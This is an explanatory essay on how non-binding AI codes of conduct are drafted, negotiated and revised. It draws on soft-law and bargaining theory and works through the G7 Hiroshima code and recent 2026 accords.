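# How non-binding AI codes of conduct are negotiated, approved and revised

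## What a non-binding AI code is and how officials draft one

A non-binding AI code is a text that sets out how governments or companies should behave when they build, sell or use artificial intelligence, without placing any legal duty on its signers. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that by 2024 a United Nations advisory body could point to hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles on AI. Better-known examples include the recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted in 2019; the code of conduct that leaders of the G7 group of large advanced economies endorsed in 2023; and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026. Civil servants or appointed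 experts usually write such a text over several drafts. Ministers, heads of government or chief executives then approve it.

Lawyers class these codes as soft law, meaning rules or commitments that lack legal force but are meant to influence conduct. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) also counts technical standards, certifications and statements of principle as soft law, and reserves "hard law" for what legislatures and executives enact.

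### Treaties, statutes, standards and company policies

Canada signed two international AI texts in February 2025. One was the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the foreign minister signed on 11 February, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The other was the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, one of a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The convention is a treaty. Signing it shows that a state intends to join, but its duties begin only after states ratify it, which means formally confirming their consent, often after a vote in parliament. No signatory had ratified it by March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), so those duties had not yet begun.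 Ratification can still make the convention law, but the summit statement will remain non-binding because it has no ratification process.

EU law provides for AI codes of practice, which companies may sign or decline. A company that signs one can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act is a statute, so it imposes those duties whether or not a company signs. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly to companies that operate in the EU market, and individuals can rely on it in national courts.

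Technical standards are usually voluntary too, but they contain specifications or test procedures detailed enough for an auditor to check a product or a firm against them. Codes tend to lack that detail. The White House Accord asks each company to hire an independent external auditor, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports finding nothing in it about who chooses the auditor or what standards the auditor applies.

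A company's own safety policy reads much like a code, but the company wrote it alone and can rewrite it alone. A signer of a code can ignore it or leave, but cannot change the text without the other signers.

### How to recognise a text that does not bind

The fullest recent guidance comes from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists who codify international law. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the Commission on 5 June 2026 with five draft conclusions that its drafting committee had worked out in May. The committee defines a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" matter because the agreement may still help a court to interpret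 a treaty, or have effects in one signer's national law. The participants' common intention decides the agreement's status, and where they have not declared it, a reader has to infer it from the text and its history taken together.

Many drafters make clear in the text that it is not legally binding. An earlier United Nations report by Mathias Forteau, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, collects the ways they do this. Governments at the 1992 Rio conference used the title, calling their text on forests a "Non-legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles". India and Nigeria opened a 2024 memorandum with the treaty-like words "Have agreed as follows" but declared in article 9 that it did not bind them under international law. The Artemis Accords of 2020, on space exploration, make the point indirectly by stating that the text is not eligible for registration under Article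 102 of the UN Charter, the article under which states register their treaties. French negotiators routinely ask for a standard disclaimer and Russian practice requires one, while the British government thinks it unnecessary where the wording already makes the status clear.

The wording can also indicate whether a text is binding. Treaty drafters typically write that the parties "shall" do something, while drafters of non-binding texts prefer "should", "will" or "intend to", along with verbs that express an attitude. In the Paris summit statement, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the signers "note" the voluntary commitments of earlier summits and "look forward to" later ones. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the phrases "affirm a shared vision" and "express our desire".

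No single verb determines whether a text is binding, though. China and the Southeast Asian states used "undertake", a common treaty word, in their 2002 declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. An arbitral tribunal still found that they had not intended a binding agreement on settling disputes, in part because elsewhere in the declaration they had merely reaffirmed existing duties or listed activities they "may explore". In another case from the United Nations report, the EU's Court of Justice saw no need to weigh "should" against "will" in a set of transatlantic regulatory guidelines, because the two sides had written that they "intend to apply" them voluntarily.

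Treaties also contain clauses that a code lacks, such as those on ratification, entry into force and the settlement of disputes. In a case between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding as a treaty, although many governments reserve that title for non-binding documents. The court gave weight to the text's entry-into-force clause and to the fact that the two ministers had signed as "duly authorized" by their governments.

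Even an express disclaimer is therefore only "normally sufficient", in the drafting committee's phrase. One view in the committee was that a disclaimer should create a presumption that the text does not bind. Opponents worried that negotiators could then disclaim legal force in one clause while the rest of the text suggested that it was binding. Fife reports that the committee settled on the weaker wording.

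The White House Accord is more clearly non-binding. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". It also falls outside the Commission's definition, because the Commission left aside agreements with private entities. The legal effect of a company's signature depends on national law.

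### Who makes the commitment

In one kind of code, governments make commitments to each other. Golpayegani and colleagues describe adherence to the OECD recommendation as a political commitment by governments to do their best to carry it out. This kind of code also includes the summit declarations, from Bletchley in 2023 to the New Delhi Declaration, which more than 80 countries signed, according to MeriTalk.

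In a second kind of code, governments address companies. The G7 code of conduct came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI that began in May 2023. Governments wrote it for organisations developing advanced AI systems, and Natorski points out that the G7 left each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is a mixed case because it is a commitment by member states that also offers guidance to private firms.

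In the third kind of code, companies themselves make the commitments. Seven firms signed the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in July 2023, and eight more joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Six companies signed the 2026 accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

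Organisers have usually kept state and company promises in separate documents. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies made their own business pledge, while leaders and ministers issued two declarations. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 combines both kinds of promise in one text. According to a list from the Canadian prime minister's office, reported in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), its signers are the leaders of six states, executives of ten companies and four civil society bodies.

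In the Paris Call, developers commit to publish known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to interrupt them, while policymakers commit to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, as ABC Color reports in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but neither country is on the Canadian list of signatories.

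### From mandate to revision

Work on a code usually begins with a mandate, an instruction from leaders or a law that specifies what officials should draft, who should do it and by when. For example, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to establish a voluntary framework for dealing with the developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). In international work, the mandate often names a working group and its chair, who runs the meetings and looks for compromises.

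In the next stage, stocktaking, the secretariat (an international organisation's permanent staff or the host country's officials) gathers existing texts and asks firms, academics and campaigners for their views. For the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN text with a chapter on AI, the states that led the process held eight thematic sessions with industry and experts.

The penholder is the person, delegation or secretariat that writes each draft and decides which comments to include. The zero draft is the first full text the penholder gives the negotiating parties. At UNESCO, an advisory group of experts prepared the preliminary draft. At the OECD, experts from governments, industry, trade unions and academia wrote an input document, which intergovernmental bodies reworked. The same South Korean chair led both the expert group and the OECD committee that took over, and steered the text towards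 something the United States could accept. That last detail comes from one anonymous interview with a government representative, but it fits the general pattern Natorski describes, in which outsiders contribute early and states decide. For the 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, the Dutch hosts prepared and negotiated the collective text before the 2,000 delegates arrived.

Delegations, each government's team of civil servants or diplomats, then negotiate the draft at the official level through rounds of comment. They send in amendments, and where they disagree, the penholder puts the rival wordings in square brackets so everyone can see the dispute. A draft might read, "Developers should [publish] [share with governments] the results of their tests." Outsiders usually see less of the process from this stage on. During the Global Digital Compact talks, non-state groups received updates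 and exchanged views on the drafts while governments negotiated amendments separately.

Delegations close the brackets by finding words that everyone can accept or by deleting the passage. They often reuse agreed language, which is wording from an earlier text that the same parties have already accepted. When the chair thinks the text is nearly done, the last step at official level may be a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates the draft with a deadline and it counts as accepted unless a party objects in time.

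Delegations refer whatever they cannot settle to more senior officials. In the G7 and G20, these are the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, who prepare the summit and bargain on their leaders' behalf. Political approval comes when ministers, heads of government or chief executives decide to endorse the text. Drafting can continue almost until approval. States were still amending the Pact for the Future, the UN text that contains the Global Digital Compact, on the day they adopted it. A government that dislikes the result can decline to endorse it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025, when more than 60 other countries endorsed the statement.

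When officials draft a code with companies, the process can be much shorter and less visible. Several firms travelled to Washington on 4 August 2026 to review the current draft of the framework that the June order had called for, and the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

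The stages after approval are reporting, in which signers or a secretariat describe what they have done, and revision. Drafters who expect to revise the text call it a living document. The OECD revised its recommendation in 2023 and 2024, and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN extended its 2024 guide to cover generative AI in 2025.

### The main instruments, 2019 to November 2026

The table below lists the main non-binding AI texts of these years by date. The third column gives the convener or the lead drafter, whichever is known, because for several summit and company texts the convener is easier to identify than the drafter.

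| Instrument | Date | Drafted or convened by | Approved by | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | 2019, revised 2023–24 | Expert group, then OECD committee | OECD Council, at ministerial level | Governments |
| G20 AI Principles | 2019 | G20 officials, following the OECD text | G20 ministers | Governments |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | Expert group, then member states | UNESCO General Conference | Governments, with guidance for firms |
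| Military AI summit texts (REAIM) | 2023 and 2024 | Dutch, then South Korean hosts | Participating governments | Mainly governments |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI | 2023 | United States | 58 states by the end of 2024 | Governments |
| White House voluntary commitments | July and September 2023 | White House | Fifteen companies | The same companies |
| G7 principles and code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 officials | G7 leaders | Developers of advanced AI |
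| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | British hosts | Participating governments | Governments |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance | 2024, extended 2025 | ASEAN officials | ASEAN ministers | Member states and firms |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Co-facilitating states | UN General Assembly | Mainly governments |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | French hosts | More than 60 countries | Governments |
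| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Independent experts appointed by the European Commission | European Commission; each company by signing | Model providers |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Indian hosts | More than 80 countries | Governments |
| US frontier model framework | August 2026 | Federal agencies | White House and the companies that agreed | Frontier developers |
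| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | White House | President Trump and six companies | Frontier developers |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | French presidency | Six states, ten companies, four civil society bodies | Governments and developers |

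## Choosing a non-binding form and what it does to the bargaining

The sponsors of an AI code of conduct must first decide whether it will bind its signers. This choice determines who must approve the code, how long approval takes and what a signer risks by later breaking its commitments. It also affects the drafting, because negotiators argue longest over wording that will burden them.

Most of the theory on this choice is older than AI policy. Political scientists and international lawyers developed it from arms control, trade and environmental agreements, with governments in mind more than companies. One of their cases is SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, which President Carter signed in 1979. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, recount that Carter stopped seeking the Senate's consent after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and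 that the Reagan administration told Moscow it would not pursue ratification. Reagan still promised to keep to the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both countries followed the rules for several years. The drafters had meant the treaty to be law, but it became a voluntary commitment without any change of wording.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) divides legal form into three parts. Obligation is how far a text legally binds the parties. Precision is how exactly its rules describe the conduct they require. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a court or other third party to interpret and apply the rules. Hard law combines binding obligations, precise rules and delegated authority, and an agreement becomes softer as any of these weakens.

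A text's legal obligation and its precision can vary independently. The UN's framework convention on climate change is a binding treaty with vague duties, while a non-binding code could set out exact test procedures and name a body to check the results. The White House Accord is weak on both obligation and precision because it creates no legal duty and states no audit standard.

Guzman and Meyer keep closer to ordinary legal usage, in which whether a text is soft depends only on whether it is binding, not on how precise it is. The three-part scheme still helps in following a negotiation, because parties can trade one property for another. A government that refuses a precise clause in a treaty might accept it in a code, or might accept the treaty if the clause is made vaguer.

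Governments can also use binding and non-binding forms together. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats hard and soft law as alternatives, complements and antagonists. The voluntary guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, complement the binding Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by spelling out its vague export-control duty. The EU code of practice complements the AI Act in a similar way.

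### Reasons to leave a text non-binding

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives four reasons governments choose informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid the political obstacles of ratification, to agree quickly and quietly, and to keep the freedom to change or renounce the deal. Informal agreements can still deal with major issues, and Lipson points out that one resolved the Cuban missile crisis.

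Guzman and Meyer think other scholars have exaggerated the benefit of avoiding ratification. In British-style parliamentary systems, the executive usually controls the legislature, so approval is often a formality. Authoritarian governments face even less of a check. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but a president can also make a binding agreement with simple majorities in both houses or, in some cases, without a vote in Congress.

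Choosing a non-binding form may more reliably reduce the procedural steps within the executive branch. Before American officials can conclude a binding agreement, they need authority under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, which gives every interested agency a chance to comment. Lower-ranking officials who know the subject can often conclude a non-binding text without such steps. Competition authorities, for example, sign information-sharing memoranda with foreign counterparts, often without formal government approval to make binding agreements.

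Freedom to change an agreement matters most when the parties doubt that its rules will suit future conditions. Guzman and Meyer distinguish two motives for departing from a rule. A government may want to exploit partners who keep complying, or it may want to push them towards a better rule. For example, a code might ask developers to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A government that comes to think the threshold obsolete can announce a new one and see whether others follow. Under a treaty, it would have to reopen negotiations or break the law. But a non-binding form also makes exploitation easier, so it suits subjects where the parties expect useful departures to outweigh selfish ones.

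Under the "loss avoidance" theory, a binding form deters more breaches but increases the parties' combined loss from each one. When one firm breaks a contract with another, a court can order it to pay damages, and the money one side loses goes to the other. A government that breaks a treaty loses reputation instead, and its partner gains nothing from that loss. Retaliation, such as a tariff, usually hurts both sides.

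The choice between a code and a treaty can depend on how much the treaty reduces the chance of a breach, as some invented figures show. Suppose that the parties lose 10 units of cooperation in any breach, and that the offender also loses 2 units of reputation under a code or 10 under a treaty. If the chance of a breach under the code is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 3.6 units. If the treaty lowers that chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss is 4 units and the code is the better choice. If the treaty lowers it to 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2 units and the parties should prefer the treaty.

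A treaty would add little where nobody has a reason to depart from a rule once everyone has adopted it. For example, twenty-seven maritime authorities use a non-binding memorandum to harmonise their inspections of foreign ships. Parts of an AI code, such as a common format for reports, may be similar, but a company that promised to delay a profitable model would clearly have a reason to break its promise.

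Risk aversion is a popular but weak explanation for why governments choose soft law. Some scholars say soft law gives governments that dislike risk an easy way out, but Guzman and Meyer reply that every other signer gets the same way out. A government that signs a non-binding code is less likely to be trapped by its own promise but more likely to see its partners break theirs, so the net effect on its risk depends on the case.

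### Reasons to want a binding text

The main argument for a treaty is credibility. Lipson describes treaties as a way for governments to stake their national reputation on a promise, which others value more because breaking it would damage that reputation. A government with a record of keeping difficult promises can also ask for more in return for its next one. Guzman and Meyer accept that a binding rule affects conduct more than an otherwise identical non-binding one, which is why they find soft law puzzling. Governments routinely write down the final terms of an important deal and then declare them unenforceable, which two large companies would rarely do.

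Reciprocity cannot fully replace legal force. Two neighbours that share a river may each keep a bargain because the other would stop if they didn't, and this works equally well whether the bargain is a treaty or a code. The threat is weaker in a large group. If one small country ignored an environmental agreement, the others would be unlikely to abandon it in response.

The legal scholar Kal Raustiala argued in 2005 that domestic campaign groups usually demand binding texts, both because they expect legal duties to change behaviour more than voluntary commitments do and because the public procedures around a treaty give them more chances to influence it. Guzman and Meyer accept the second reason with some reservations. They are less sure about the first, since experienced groups ought to notice when a voluntary text would serve them better.

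### Bargaining abroad and at home

Negotiators also have to win support at home. Robert Putnam's 1988 article on two-level games describes governments as bargaining with foreign counterparts and, at the same time, with the ministries, legislators and interest groups whose support they need. Putnam called the set of deals those groups would accept a win-set. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. A small win-set can still be an advantage, because a negotiator who can credibly warn that parliament will reject a clause may get a concession in exchange for leaving it in.

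A code without legal force needs no ratification vote, so fewer people at home can block it and the government can accept a wider range of wordings. But the negotiator can no longer cite the risk of losing that vote. The negotiator still needs domestic approval, though it may take the form of informal consent, which Putnam also counted as ratification. For an AI code, this may mean satisfying an economics ministry or a few large developers, even though the legislature has no say.

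### Why a longer-lasting deal takes longer to negotiate

Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that governments must choose one of several possible deals before they can carry it out. Earlier theorists had concentrated on whether governments would keep their promises, and argued that cooperation is easier when the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a government that cheats has more to lose. Fearon agrees, but adds that a long future also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, since it would benefit from them for longer.

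In the model, two governments bargain over two possible deals. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather have either than none. Each waits for the other to give in, and both go without the benefits of an agreement until one does. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Once one side concedes, the governments carry out the deal, though each could gain for a while by cheating. They will keep the deal if they care enough about the future, can detect cheating quickly and have little to gain from it.

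Governments bargain with this enforcement phase in mind. If each side prefers a deal that would hold, they have a reason to bargain over which one to adopt. If only one deal would hold, the government opposing it may as well concede at once. If neither would hold, a government has no reason to bargain seriously. It can refuse indefinitely or accept the other side's wording with no intention of following it.

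In an example adapted from Fearon's model, two governments disagree over one clause of an AI text, and both would keep to the deal whether or not it was binding. Each gains 2 units a year if its preferred wording wins and loses 1 unit for each month it holds out. Each has 20 units at stake if the text is binding and they expect it to last ten years, but only 4 if it is a code that they will revise after two.

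Neither government knows exactly when the other will give in. In the outcome that produces delay, each concedes at a steady rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. Let S be the stake, c the monthly loss from waiting and p the monthly rate at which the rival concedes. Waiting brings an expected gain of p × S per month and a loss of c, so a government is indifferent when p = c/S.

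For the binding text, p is 1/20, so each government concedes at a rate of 5 per cent a month. Either concession ends the dispute, which makes the combined rate 2c/S, or 10 per cent a month. The average delay is the inverse of that rate:

Expected delay = S/2c = 20/2 = 10 months.

The same calculation for the code gives 4/2, or 2 months.

| | Binding text lasting ten years | Code with revision after two years |
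|---|---|---|
| Stake for each government | 20 units | 4 units |
| Rate at which each concedes | 5% a month | 25% a month |
| Expected delay | 10 months | 2 months |
| Chance that the dispute is still open after ten months | 37% | Under 1% |
| Expected cost of waiting for both together | 20 units | 4 units |

The last row shows that, on average, the two governments together lose as much by waiting as the better wording is worth to the winner.

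The example assumes that each government knows the other's stake and costs, and that a benefit in year ten counts as much as one today. It also assumes that only two wordings are possible, that the text's term starts when the parties agree, and that neither side concedes at the outset. Without that last assumption, the dispute could end sooner. Fearon's own formula divides the value of the prize by the two sides' combined waiting costs and, unlike the example, discounts future benefits. He discusses fixed-term deals without a formula and concludes that a shorter term brings quicker agreement.

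Fearon finds the same effect when governments know how much they lose by waiting but can only estimate their rival's loss. A government that loses little then holds out to show that it can, and delay still grows as both sides place more weight on the future.

### How well the model fits a code

The delay formula does not include legal force. The delays of 10 months and 2 months differ only because the parties expect the wording to matter for different lengths of time, and a treaty that lasted only two years would also put 4 units at stake. Non-binding texts can also last, as the OECD recommendation has since 2019, with amendments, and negotiators often reuse wording from one code in the next as agreed language. A government that expects its wording to last or be reused has more at stake than a two-year revision date suggests.

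Governments may also lose less by waiting when the text is weak. In the example, each government loses 1 unit a month while negotiating either a treaty or a code, but part of that loss is the benefit the parties forgo until they agree. If a code would bring them only half as much benefit as a treaty, the monthly loss might fall to 0.5 units. The expected delay for the code would then be 4 months, which is still shorter than for the treaty, but by a smaller margin.

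The restriction to two wordings is a more serious problem, because drafters can usually invent a third. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer once the parties can make compromise offers. Some models then produce immediate agreement, while others still produce long delays. His account therefore fits best when officials have reduced a dispute to two rival phrases in brackets and neither delegation can easily get a new offer from its capital.

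Codes usually have more than two signers, which weakens a government's power to hold out because the others can go ahead without it. Fearon argues that the risk of being left out has much the same effect as impatience. When European governments negotiated the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany hinted at a separate free-trade area whenever talks with Britain stalled. Leaving one country out of a non-binding code is easier still, because the text needs no minimum number of ratifications. A state whose signature gives the code its value, such as the home of the largest developers, can still hold out.

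Fearon illustrates the argument with examples and does not claim to have tested it systematically. Governments usually agree quickly on short-lived matters, such as a joint intervention to steady a currency, while disputes over borders can last for decades. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the parties made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, such deadlines passed three times while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Fearon attributes the hard bargaining to the parties' expectation that the result would bind them. He acknowledges other causes of delay, such as technical complexity and the time needed to build support at home.

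### What easy agreement and high compliance prove

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give a reason to doubt that a code is a success just because officials finish it in two months and every signer then follows it. They were answering scholars who had found that governments mostly comply with international agreements although almost nobody enforces them. Those scholars concluded that breaches usually come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that consultation, assistance and openness are better remedies than punishment.

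Downs and colleagues reply with the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent has done any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds hardly any difference. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras now play easier pieces. Governments likewise choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the promises were easy to keep.

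Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They connect depth to enforcement with a model of two countries whose tariffs begin at 100 per cent. Two periods of retaliation against a cheat are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting, so they require longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

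SALT II allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 per cent between its signing and 1985. With the cruise missiles it permitted on bombers, total nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Observing these limits voluntarily took little restraint, and Reagan still accused the Soviet Union of violating them. In environmental policy, Downs and colleagues report that most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging gases came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified.

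Downs and colleagues' best evidence that deeper promises need stronger enforcement comes from trade. When governments agreed to lower more barriers in the Uruguay Round, they also made it much harder for a country that lost a dispute to block the ruling or the retaliation that followed. Some arms agreements from the end of the Cold War do not fit the theory well, because they required large reductions without special enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the collapse of the Soviet system had already changed what Moscow would have done without the agreements. That is plausible, but it shows how much their measure of depth, which they admit is crude, relies on a guess about what states would have done without an agreement.

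This is at least as hard to guess for AI developers, whose practices change from one model to the next, but it is still the right thing to look for. A company that already commissions outside tests gives up nothing by promising to continue, and a perfect record of keeping that promise would not show whether it would have accepted a more demanding one.

### Whether freedom from sanctions lets parties promise more

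Raustiala drew nearly the opposite conclusion about what a non-binding text can contain. Guzman and Meyer, who share this view, describe it as an exchange. A government that accepts a non-binding form gives up some assurance that its partners will comply, and should be able to obtain stronger substantive commitments in return. Its partners can risk making them because failure would bring no legal penalty. On this argument, a non-binding text may change behaviour more than a treaty would, because governments would agree in a treaty only to what they were certain they could deliver.

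Downs and colleagues distinguish the depth written into an agreement from the depth its signers achieve. Freedom from sanctions could well produce bolder language, as Raustiala expected, but that language could still have little effect, as the tariff model implies. A signer who promises ten improvements and delivers six has done more than one who promises three and delivers all of them, though the second has the better compliance record.

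Fearon's model suggests that a government may also agree to bold promises because it never expected to follow the text, and so loses nothing by giving way on the wording. An ambitious clause in a non-binding code may therefore be there because its supporters conceded on legal form to get it, or because its opponents thought it not worth opposing. The drafting history can help to show which. Opponents probably took the clause seriously if they obtained a disclaimer or a weaker reporting duty in return, and probably did not if they accepted it without comment.

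### Four predictions

These arguments lead to four predictions about AI codes.

Officials are likely to finish non-binding texts sooner than treaties on similar subjects, and soonest when they expect an early revision. The evidence so far is suggestive. The 2023 military AI summit had its text ready before it opened, while scholars whose work Natorski reviews stress that states have struggled to agree in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. But the UN talks concern limits on a class of weapons, and the summit text was a general call to action, so subject matter could explain much of the difference. A fairer comparison would follow disputes over similar clauses in binding and non-binding texts, and allow for summit dates that force negotiators to stop.

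Non-binding texts will probably also be vaguer, because parties who doubt that anyone will comply have little reason to settle exactly what compliance means. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, pairs "enormous global opportunities" with possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Natorski finds similar pairings in other intergovernmental texts on AI. Such wording lets parties who are enthusiastic about AI and parties who are worried about it sign the same text without agreeing on what to do next. Raustiala's argument, however, suggests that voluntary texts will contain stronger promises. Successive drafts can show which effect prevails, because they record whether a number, a deadline or a named recipient for test results survived the negotiation.

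More governments and companies are likely to sign a code than to accept the same duties in law, because they lose less if they fail to comply and fewer people at home can block it. The totals so far are consistent with this, since the New Delhi Declaration had dozens of signers when the Council of Europe's AI convention still had no ratifications. However, the two texts contain different promises, and a code may attract many signers only because its promises are shallow. Signing a code also has some drawbacks, since otherwise the United States and Britain would have had little reason to refuse the Paris statement in 2025.

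Bargaining should become harder once the parties expect the text to have legal effects. In the worked example, suppose the governments now see an even chance that a regulator will copy the code's wording into a rule lasting ten years. The expected stake rises from 4 units to 12, halfway between 4 and 20, and the expected delay rises from 2 months to 6, even though the code is still voluntary. The EU code of practice allows a direct test because it is linked to the AI Act. If the prediction is right, companies and governments there should have brought in lawyers early, argued longest over the clauses a regulator could apply, and argued little over general statements of purpose.

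## From mandate to agreed text in the G7 code of conduct

On 20 May 2023, at a summit in Hiroshima, the leaders of the G7 told their ministers to start discussions on generative AI. On 30 October the leaders endorsed a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Officials negotiated it in private, but the governments published a list of candidate principles in September and a fuller draft in October. Much of the code's wording also appears in commitments that American companies made to the White House in July. Outsiders can therefore follow many clauses from one version to the next, though they can rarely tell which government asked for a change.

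### The mandate of May 2023

The G7 leaders asked for a working group and for discussions "by the end of this year", according to the statement quoted in Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). They also wanted officials to take stock of the technology immediately. RTÉ reported that the group would cover subjects ranging from copyright to disinformation. The deadline was loosely worded. Ukrinform's *G7 calls to adopt international technical standards for artificial intelligence*, which relays a Reuters story, gives it as the date for setting up the forum. Ministers later treated it as the date for finishing the work.

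The G7 leaders had not asked for a code when the idea came up on 31 May at the Trade and Technology Council, a regular meeting of EU and American officials. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's digital policy chief, announced that the two sides would draft a voluntary code and propose it jointly to the G7 leaders, as Inside Privacy reports in *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*. She promised a draft within weeks, according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). The EU's AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called "way too late", as quoted in The New Daily's *'We need to act now'* (2023).

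The United States had its own candidate text by late July. In *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo wrote that they would use the Hiroshima AI Process to "expand and internationalise" the new company commitments. In a statement on 7 September, the G7 (2023) digital ministers made a code one of four parts of their programme. No public record shows whether the planned EU-US draft ever reached the working group, or who persuaded the others to draft a code when their mandate was for discussions.

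### Chairing the talks and holding the pen

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and Yoichi Iida of its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which is responsible for telecommunications and digital policy, chaired the working group. In 2019 he had chaired the G20 task force that produced AI principles drawn from the OECD's, and later that year he became chair of the OECD's digital policy committee, according to a conference biography, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Yoichi Iida* (2025). *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024), a set of his slides, begins the history of the OECD principles with a Japanese proposal at a G7 meeting in 2016. He therefore knew both the agreed language and the OECD staff who could help with the new text.

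Governments that negotiate a text together can assign the drafting to the chair's own officials, a permanent secretariat, one or more delegations, or outside experts. The chair's officials hear every delegation's objections and can revise a draft quickly, but they work for a government with its own interests. A secretariat looks more neutral, though it depends on its members for instructions and may be slower. A delegation that supplies the first text starts from its own preferences, and the others must then argue for each change. Experts can write a technically sound draft but cannot commit any government to it, which is one reason states reworked the expert drafts at UNESCO and the OECD.

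*Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the G7 has fewer options because it has no permanent staff. In 2023 the OECD secretariat wrote a factual report, and the working group negotiated the principles and the code. Iida's biography credits him with leading the discussion to agreement, but no published document identifies who was responsible for drafting. Japanese officials probably compiled the drafts, since they ran the meetings, and the wording suggests that they took much of their material from the American commitments.

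With a joint draft, the EU and the US, the two members that differed most clearly over regulation, would have written the text. Any compromise between them might well have satisfied the other governments, but those governments could have changed little in it without reopening the EU-US negotiation.

### Why a stocktaking came first

The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) combines G7 members' answers to an OECD questionnaire about generative AI with a short history of the technology. The OECD secretariat compiled the report in July and August. The members' shared concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They also named opportunities, including higher productivity, better health care and help with climate change.

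The officials began with a stocktaking because the leaders had ordered one, but starting there had advantages. A questionnaire lets a government name its concerns without defending a particular wording, and it gives the chair a list of subjects that no delegation can later call irrelevant. Takemi, who has advised the Japanese government and views the process as a whole favourably, describes the report in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* as a shared baseline for governments that were taking different approaches to regulation.

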